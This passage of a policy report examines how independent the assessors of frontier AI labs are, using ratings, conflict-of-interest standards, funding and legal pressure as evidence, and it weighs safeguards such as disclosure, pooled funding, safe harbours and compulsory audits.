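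None of this looks like favouritism, but four pairs are far too few to rule it out. Comparing assessors also can't reveal a bias they all share. An assessor who takes no money from Anthropic's investors may still have friends at the company or agree with its view of AI risk.

### Why agreement proves less than it seems

Ratings of companies' social and environmental conduct are a useful comparison because they also turn scattered disclosures into one score. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared such ratings from six agencies. The average correlation between two agencies' ratings was 0.54, where 1 means the scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation between credit ratings from Moody's and S&P was above 0.9.

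On the five shared labs, the institute's scores correlate at 0.87 with SaferAI's and 0.93 with Stanford's, while SaferAI's and Stanford's correlate at 0.68. AI assessors therefore seem to agree more than the agencies Berg and colleagues studied. But with only five labs, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.87 correlation runs from about zero to 0.99. Removing xAI cuts the correlation between SaferAI's and Stanford's scores from 0.68 to 0.40.

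The assessors also share evidence, since the institute's grades draw partly on the work of all three others in the table. The institute borrows from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, and it bases its grades for current harms partly on two safety benchmarks from the Stanford centre that publishes the transparency index.

This borrowing probably doesn't explain the top and bottom of the ranking. Judging by the published letter grades, Anthropic would still lead the five labs and xAI would still come last if the institute dropped safety frameworks. A harder problem is that every assessor relies mainly on what companies publish, so a lab that publishes little loses marks in all four assessments. xAI came last in all four, which could be because its practices are the worst of the five or because it describes them least.

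Berg and colleagues also examined why the agencies disagreed. Differences in what the agencies covered accounted for 38% of the divergence, differences in weights for 6%, and differences in how they measured the same thing for the remaining 56%. The measurement differences were partly due to a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced the scores it gave that company in individual categories.

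The same may be true of AI. SaferAI scored Meta higher than Google DeepMind, which Stelling and colleagues explain by noting that other assessors look beyond frameworks. But when the institute's reviewers graded frameworks alone, using SaferAI's indicators, they still put Google DeepMind ahead, with a C to Meta's C-. Both companies had updated their frameworks in the meantime, which might account for the reversal. If it doesn't, two groups of experts reached different conclusions from similar evidence, and pressure isn't needed to explain why. A difference between two assessors' grades is therefore weak evidence that either is biased.

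### When the assessor has a cause

The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and its index rewards companies for supporting one of its own projects. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Endorsing the statement is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. The entry in the grading sheets describes the statement as a letter backed by a broad coalition and doesn't mention that the institute organised it.

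The institute argues that endorsing the statement commits a company publicly to restraint and puts safety above competition. No company has endorsed it as an organisation, but Z.ai's chief executive signed it, as did six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's press release for its winter edition, mentioned the Z.ai signature as a sign that industry leaders recognise the danger.

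One objection is that a company could oppose a ban and still test its models thoroughly, so the indicator measures agreement with a policy more than it measures safety. A company that signed and changed nothing else would also get credit. In the institute's favour, a lab's willingness to accept limits is relevant to how it might behave under competition, and readers can see the indicator and discount it.

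Another of the ten indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey. The institute has a better case for including this one, since a company that answers gives the public information it would not otherwise have. But a grade that rewards cooperation with the assessor still measures a company's public relations along with its conduct.

If reviewers weigh the ten indicators equally, each counts for a tenth of one domain and so for a sixtieth of the overall grade. Raising one of them from an F to an A+ would add

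4.3 / 60 ≈ 0.07

to the overall score. xAI missed a D- by 0.05, so it might have avoided its F by returning the questionnaire. OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+ and might have earned one if its leaders had signed the statement. These are maximum effects under equal weights. An improvement of one letter on a single indicator would add less than 0.02, which wouldn't have been enough for either company.

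The reviewers don't seem to have given these two indicators much weight. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba did neither, yet both got a D for information sharing. A single letter grade covers a range of 0.3, so any difference between them in that domain added less than 0.05 to the gap between their overall scores. That could still have decided their order, because the gap was only 0.01.

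A third indicator covers lobbying on AI laws, and the institute lobbies too. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. Raising all three indicators from F to A+ would add only 0.22 to a company's score, well below Anthropic's 0.38 lead over OpenAI. Through these indicators, the institute's advocacy could therefore change a letter grade near a boundary, but it couldn't have put Anthropic first.

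Axios reported Mistral's complaint that the institute's index penalises companies that release their models openly. The Stanford scores partly support this. Among the eight companies that both indexes cover, DeepSeek, which releases its models openly, ranks fourth in Stanford's index but seventh in the institute's. Mistral does badly in both. However, the Stanford team graded it on Mistral Medium 3, which wasn't an open model, so its Stanford score of 18 doesn't settle whether the institute treats openness unfairly.

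### Harsh verdicts and weakened promises

Assessors mostly did not grade well-connected labs leniently when those labs weakened their safety promises, though they would have had good reason to if they were protecting them. Semafor reported in July 2025 that SaferAI thought no company was close to strong risk management, including those, like Anthropic, that promote their concern for safety.

SaferAI also lowered scores for particular changes. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 committed the company to letting outsiders test its safeguards. The August version dropped that promise and replaced "would" with "may" in several others. It also removed specific limits on dangerous abilities. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks. xAI's overall score fell from 18% in July 2025 to 16% in their study.

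Google DeepMind's third framework no longer named the internal councils responsible for safety. It also allowed the company to justify releasing a model by comparing the added risk with the risk from competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues lowered several of the framework's scores for such changes, but its total stayed at 20%, perhaps because the new version also covered more kinds of risk.

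An earlier drop is less informative. SaferAI scored both Anthropic and Google DeepMind lower in July 2025 than in October 2024, but in between it had stopped counting model cards and research papers, so labs that publish a lot would have lost marks even if their practices had stayed the same.

The institute's treatment of Anthropic is harder to interpret. Anthropic's framework once committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's main reason for the February 2026 rewrite was that the risk depends on what every leading developer does. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still received a B- for its framework, the highest grade in that domain, and its overall score fell by only 0.01.

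The reviewers judged Anthropic's framework to be the most detailed of the nine companies', and the other leading labs had weakened their own pledges. Both facts could explain why the grade doesn't reflect the reviewers' written disapproval, though a sceptic could say that they avoided marking Anthropic down. Without the individual grades, nobody outside the institute can tell whether Anthropic lost marks for the change and regained them elsewhere.

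Harsh grades also don't fully show how assessors respond to pressure. A C+ might have been a C in an earlier draft, and readers never see assessments that someone decided not to publish.

### Do labs change after a bad grade?

The clearest effect of any grade came after the first Stanford index in October 2023. For the second edition, published in May 2024, the team asked companies to write reports on their own practices, and 14 did. Wan and colleagues found that, on average, companies made new information public on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. These disclosures accounted for about half the points earned by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer. Some companies set up internal processes to prepare for the index. The average score rose from 37 to 58.

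The index very probably caused much of this improvement, because the companies disclosed the information in reports written for it. But the gains didn't last. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies the team contacted submitted reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025, when the team contacted more companies and used harder criteria. Anthropic and Mistral both stopped writing their own reports, but Anthropic's score fell by only 5 points, while Mistral's fell by 37.

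Wan and colleagues also noticed that all five Frontier Model Forum members they scored ranked in the middle. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing position but gain little from coming first. If so, grades would put the most pressure on companies near the bottom and hardly any on those in the middle.

There is less evidence that grades make labs safer. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's index after publishing a more detailed framework, the sort of improvement assessors recommend. But the institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, so Meta might have made this change without a grade.

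The clearest failure is that by summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their promises to pause, although assessors had been grading them for years. A low grade does a lab much less harm than falling behind a competitor, and Anthropic gave competition as its main reason.

### Tests that would settle the question

SaferAI's method would suit an experiment in blind grading, in which scorers don't know which company they are judging. It divides twelve frameworks into 780 separate judgements. An editor could remove company names and distinctive job titles from each passage, then give copies to scorers with and without ties to the lab concerned. Half of each group would see the lab's name. The effect of the tie would be

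(tied, named − tied, blind) − (untied, named − untied, blind)

Suppose that scorers with ties to a lab give its passages an average of 48% when they see the lab's name and 41% when they don't. For scorers without ties, the averages are 42% and 40%. The lab's reputation adds 2 points even among scorers without ties, and having a tie adds another 5.

If individual scores for the same passage typically vary by 20 points, detecting a 5-point bias four times out of five would take about 500 passages, all scored once under each of the four conditions. SaferAI already has enough passages. Recruiting enough scorers would be harder, because the bias of two or three people is weak evidence of bias in others. Some scorers would also recognise a lab from its style, so the researchers should ask them to guess its name and check whether the result differs when they guess correctly.

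A lottery should decide who scores which lab, since people might otherwise volunteer for the labs they admire. Researchers can't randomise which assessors have friends at OpenAI, but they could randomise some other pressures. For example, a foundation could promise a randomly chosen half of the assessors it funds that it would renew their grants whatever they published. If that half then wrote harsher reports than the others about labs in which the foundation's donors held shares, that would be strong evidence that fear of losing the grant had softened the others' reports.

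Comparing draft scores with final scores would test how company responses affect the grades. Scores in the 2025 Stanford index rose after companies saw their drafts, but such a rise can happen without any pressure. Suppose a scorer makes ten mistakes on 100 one-point indicators, five in the company's favour and five against it. The mistakes cancel out, so the draft total is right. If the company points out only the five that hurt it, the final score will be five points too high, even though every correction was accurate.

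To help distinguish pressure from legitimate reasons for changing a grade, an assessor could keep each draft and record whether a change followed a new disclosure, a factual correction or an argument about interpretation. Outside scorers would then judge the disputed items without knowing what the lab had said. They would also check a sample of items the lab hadn't challenged, to find mistakes in the lab's favour. If the assessor had conceded points that the outside scorers would have upheld, and had done so mostly for labs that controlled its access or funding, that would be good evidence of pressure. The comparison wouldn't detect criticism that the assessor left out of the first draft because it expected the lab to object.

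## Which safeguards keep an assessment candid

Nobody has tested these safeguards in experiments on people who assess AI labs, so the evidence for most of them comes from other fields or from a few months of practice at the labs. The easiest safeguard to adopt is for assessors to disclose their ties to the labs.

### Declaring ties and stepping aside

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for third-party evaluations, dates from December 2025. It bars a lab from controlling its evaluator's organisation or finances, and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest and complete a checklist. The forum lists Transluce, METR and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio as early users.

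Evaluators also wrote the rules. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) mentions that METR staff contributed to the standard. American accountants likewise set their own auditing standards until 2002, when Congress created a board to oversee them after the Enron accounting scandal. Experts can write good rules for their own work, but they may overlook ties that most of them share.

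Bak-Coleman thinks this happened with AEF-1. The standard runs to about 19 pages and cites 39 works, nearly all of them on AI, but he found no engagement with the large literature on conflicts of interest. Medical journal editors cover the subject in about a page. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator, Andy, who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation firm with money from the company's investor. While Andy is assessing the company, it offers to quadruple his salary. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal his conflicts of interest.

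The table lists the gaps Bak-Coleman identifies, a rule that might close each one, and the difficulty that rule would create. He takes the rules on recent jobs and rival labs from a scientific journal and two heart associations. The other rules are possible extensions.

| Gap in AEF-1 | A rule that might close it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Recent jobs and consulting | Declare all work for labs in the past four years | Readers can't tell loyalty from a grudge |
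| Job offers | Declare talks when they begin, and leave the project | A small evaluator may have no replacement |
| Control by a rival lab | Treat a competitor's stake like the lab's own | Many investors who understand AI own shares in a lab |
| Relatives and friends | Ask about siblings and close friends by name | Intrusive, and hard to check |
| Donors' shares | Publish large donors' holdings in labs | Donors may refuse and give elsewhere |
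| Hope of future access | Guarantee the next assessment, whatever the findings | Only the lab can give the guarantee |

A defender of AEF-1 could answer that its general duty to disclose conflicts covers Andy, even if no question mentions sisters. METR disclosed one evaluator's job talks with Anthropic although the checklist's question about employment didn't require it, which gives this answer some support. People involved with the Forum had pointed Bak-Coleman to the standard after his first article. The Forum does not appear to have replied publicly to his second, which is only days old.

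Disclosure can't do much about the hope of future access, because evaluators who disclose that hope will still have it. In the Forum's letter of September 2026, the signatories go beyond disclosure and call on labs to protect evaluators from retaliation over their methods as well as their findings. They also want several evaluators in each lab, free to publish their disagreements, which would make an unusually lenient report easier to spot. Some of the signatories run organisations that would get this work. The agreements OpenAI signed two months later fell short of several of the letter's conditions.

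METR's policy relies on the single broad question of whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less. This covers friendships, job offers and anything else a list might miss. But METR's staff have to answer for the outsider, often about a colleague they like. Gyges and Bak-Coleman are real outsiders, and both thought METR's ties undermined its independence. METR could put the question to a few people with no connection to AI, such as retired auditors, and take the staff member off the project if most of them said yes.

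Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can also make the advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar up close. Some of the advisers earned more if the guess was high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when the guessers didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did.

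The guessers discounted the advice after the disclosure, but not enough, and their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18. Disclosure left the advisers with more money and the guessers with less. Cain and colleagues suggest that an adviser may exaggerate to make up for the expected discount, or may feel that fair warning makes exaggeration acceptable.

The effect may be smaller among AI assessors, who publish under their own names and whose critics can check some of what they write. Disclosure can also deter people from accepting conflicts. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found in *Nothing to Declare* that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it. Many AI assessors have that choice, because they decide which grants and contracts to accept. Together, the two results support requiring assessors to declare their ties, but not the common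 assumption that a declared conflict is harmless.

### Control over the text

Editorial control is meant to protect evaluators who depend on a lab for access. METR's dealings with Anthropic offer some evidence that it can work. In May 2026, METR used some non-public material to review the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI's role in AI research (METR, 2026). METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and objected to the sample size, questions and framing of a survey Anthropic had cited about the use of its models. Five months later, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". But METR is unusually well known, and a new evaluator could not count on the same treatment.

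A lab that can't change an evaluator's conclusions may still be able to remove the evidence for them. METR therefore negotiates the right to tell readers whether a lab redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

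In its November assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, METR had to state that most of the key evidence was missing. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was confidential. Readers can compare the two statements and see that the November findings depend far more on trusting METR.

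Comparative assessors could easily do the same by stating how much of a lab's grade depends on information the lab gave them in confidence.

### Who pays and who chooses

An evaluator can protect its independence by refusing payment from labs, as METR does. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues instead that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, and takes larger, established industries as its model. An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on donors, some of whom own shares in labs, while one that accepts it is paid by the companies it assesses, much like a credit rating agency.

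The Forum proposes banning payments that depend on the findings, but a lab that pays a flat fee could still hire a different assessor the next year.

The common fund that Tech Policy Press proposed would weaken this threat. Suppose five labs each put $10 million a year into a fund that gives ten evaluators $5 million each. A lab that dislikes one evaluator's report can't cancel that evaluator's grant. It can leave the fund, but the evaluator would lose only $1 million, and so would each of the other nine, including any that the lab likes. A compulsory levy would remove even that option. Listed companies in the United States pay a levy to finance the board that oversees their auditors.

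Who runs the fund would still matter, because the labs might all prefer lenient evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which would help start the fund, describes practices for using outside assessments "where appropriate", a phrase that leaves a lot to the labs' judgement.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) also proposes taking away the lab's choice of auditor. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, with money from an industry fee. But the fee would be opt-in, so a lab that feared a strict auditor could stay out.

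The best evidence for neutral assignment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to have an environmental audit every year and each chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to change the rules for a random half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors more for being accurate.

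Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particulates, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories they audited then cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favorable report.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment. The repeat measurements may have mattered a lot, and they would be the hardest part to copy in AI. A second team could rerun a test of whether a model can break into a computer network, but it would have more trouble repeating a judgement about whether a lab's managers take safety seriously.

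A government clearinghouse could also bring political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and expects partisan influence over them to grow. An administration that favoured one lab might try to influence which auditor that lab got. Choosing auditors at random from a public list would make that harder, although officials could still decide who was on the list.

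These proposals would do little for the people who write scorecards, because the labs don't pay them. Longer grants would help them more. An assessor who publishes a scorecard every year faces a renewal decision after each edition on a one-year grant, but only after every fifth edition on a five-year grant. An endowment like the Future of Life Institute's removes most of these decisions, but few donors offer one.

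### Rules for grading

Donors, friends and lawyers can influence a grade only where the method leaves someone a choice, so a stricter method limits the influence of all three.

Fixing criteria in advance has the strongest support, because trial registration made it harder for drug researchers to pick a flattering result afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers now choose their weights after seeing the evidence. They could instead write them down first. If a lab then did something the indicators didn't cover, a reviewer could still change a weight but would have to explain why.

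Publishing the evidence for each score, as SaferAI does, lets readers catch an assessor who has misread a document. It is less useful against omissions, since most readers won't know about a document the assessor left out.

Having several reviewers limits the influence of any one of them, and using the median, or middle grade, instead of the average limits it further. Suppose four reviewers give a lab 2.0, 2.3, 2.3 and 2.7. A fifth thinks it deserves 2.0 but hopes to work there and gives it 4.0. The average rises from 2.26 to 2.66, which on the institute's scale turns a C into a C+. The median is 2.3 either way. Neither method would help if most of the panel hoped to work at the lab.

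Confidential grades protect reviewers from retaliation, but they also hide favouritism. The institute could publish each domain's grades without names and in random order. Readers would see whether the reviewers agreed, and a lab would struggle to find out who had given it an F. A reviewer with well-known opinions might still be easy to identify.

Most assessors need a way for labs to correct mistakes. A good rule would give every lab the same fixed period to identify factual errors and supply evidence. The assessor would then decide what to change, and the lab could not delay or veto the report. Someone other than the lab should check for errors that favour it.

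Labs can also prepare for a test if they know the questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes attempts to prevent this with software that lets an evaluator test a model without showing the lab the prompts. Google took part in one such project, but the partners published only the method, without a score for the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined demonstrated a similar method with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with five rows of a public dataset standing in for a confidential test on biological risks. The method seems promising, especially for tests too dangerous to publish, but neither project published a verdict on a leading model.

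### Legal protection

A safe harbour addresses the legal threat most directly. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) calls for one that covers account bans as well as lawsuits, perhaps with a university or other independent body deciding whose accounts to protect.

Software security offers a precedent for protecting researchers from legal action. Many companies promise not to sue researchers who report flaws in good faith, and in 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge such researchers under the main federal law against hacking. Experts at a workshop described by Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, called for legal protection for AI evaluators too. One speaker, Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests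 and they grade themselves".

The European Union's Code of Practice already contains something close to a safe harbour. Its signatories generally promise to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the models' chains of thought and versions with the fewest safety measures. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data. A signatory can delay publication for at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when the findings would materially increase the risk. These terms are much better for evaluators than OpenAI's 2025 contracts, which required written approval and set no such limit.

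However, the labs still write the criteria for selecting these evaluators, and they don't have to sign the code, which Meta declined to do in 2025. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence, could help narrow the labs' discretion. The code's promise covers people who test models, so it wouldn't protect someone who had only written a scorecard.

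Early dismissal helps assessors when a company sues them over their speech, as it helped the Center for Countering Digital Hate against X. It does little about subpoenas. US federal rules already require lawyers to avoid placing an undue burden on people who receive a subpoena, and a court can make those who ignore this duty pay the recipient's legal fees. But a small non-profit may have to go to court to recover those fees, which is the expense it was trying to avoid. Requiring a company to get a judge's permission before demanding documents from its critics would help more.

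Insurance and defence funds spread the cost of lawsuits. Reporters Shield, a membership scheme launched in 2023, helps news organisations and non-profits defend themselves against lawsuits over their investigative reporting. Suppose 50 AI assessors and watchdogs set up a similar fund, and each has a 2% chance per year of facing a lawsuit that costs $300,000. Each would contribute $6,000 a year to cover the expected cost. If lawsuits were independent, members would face two or more in about one year out of four, and $900,000 in reserves would cover every lawsuit in 98% of years.

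Legal actions against the labs' critics are likely to come several at a time. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits in one dispute. A legal defense fund that covered only the labs' critics could run out of money the first time this happened. Assessors would be safer in a larger fund that also covered journalists and environmental groups.

Whistleblower laws give an assessor's potential sources limited protection. California's SB 53 protects certain lab employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers, but it does not protect them if they take the same facts to a non-profit that grades labs. European Union law can protect a person who goes public, for instance if the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. Where the law protects only official reports, an assessor benefits only if a report leads to an investigation and some of the results become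 public.

### Compulsory audits

A law can force a lab to admit an auditor. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys other US plans for outside assessment, from state and federal bills to industry proposals.

If the lab chooses and pays the auditor, a compulsory audit recreates much of the issuer-pays arrangement. Factories in Gujarat had to pay for their own compulsory audits, and those audits missed most violations. Compulsion may even make this worse. A company that volunteers for an audit may want one that customers will believe, but a company that only wants to satisfy the law has more reason to look for the most lenient auditor.

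Enron's audits were compulsory too. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress let companies keep paying their auditors but banned auditors from selling many other services to the same client. It also required audit firms to change the partner in charge every five years, and made companies wait a year before hiring members of the audit team into certain senior finance jobs. Similar rules for AI would raise doubts about Accenture's other business with Anthropic. A waiting period would also make a job offer during an assessment less tempting.

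Legislators could make auditors less dependent on the labs they assess by funding audits through a levy and having a neutral body choose the auditor. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

A weak audit could be worse than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. A lab that passed an easy audit could cite it in court or use it to dismiss a harsh scorecard whose author had seen less evidence. Compulsory audits would help scorecard writers mainly if the law also required labs to publish the results.

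### Safeguards and the pressures they cover

The table shows what each safeguard can do about the four pressures. A dash means that it does little or nothing.

| Safeguard | Money | Seats and jobs | Access | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Reveals the tie, but readers may not discount enough | Reveals the tie, but not which way it pulls | – | – |
| Recusal | Impractical if one donor funds the whole organisation | Works if someone else can do the job | – | – |
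| Editorial control and redaction statements | Stops a funder from changing the text | – | Protects conclusions, but the lab can still remove evidence | – |
| Refusing lab payment | Removes direct payment, but not donors' shares | – | – | – |
| Pooled funds and levies | Weaken any one lab's threat to stop paying | – | – | – |
| Neutral assignment | Stops labs from shopping for a lenient evaluator | – | Removes the need to please a lab to be hired again | – |
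| Longer grants | Make renewal decisions rarer | – | – | – |
| Fixed criteria, published evidence and several reviewers | Leave less room to favour a donor | Limit one reviewer's influence | Leave less room to reward a helpful lab | Make factual claims easier to defend |
| Safe harbours | – | – | Prevent some account bans | Prevent some lawsuits by labs that take part |
| Early dismissal and defence funds | – | – | – | Cut the cost of lawsuits, but early dismissal does little about subpoenas |
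| Whistleblower protection | – | Protects some lab employees | May bring facts out through official channels | Protects some sources, mainly when they go to the authorities |
| Compulsory audits | Recreate issuer-pays if the lab chooses and pays | – | Guarantee entry for auditors, but not for scorecard writers | – |
| Still uncovered | Hopes of a future gift, and donors' undeclared shares | Friendships, and jobs that nobody has offered yet | A lab's willingness to answer a scorecard's questions | Broad subpoenas, and fear of a lawsuit that never comes |
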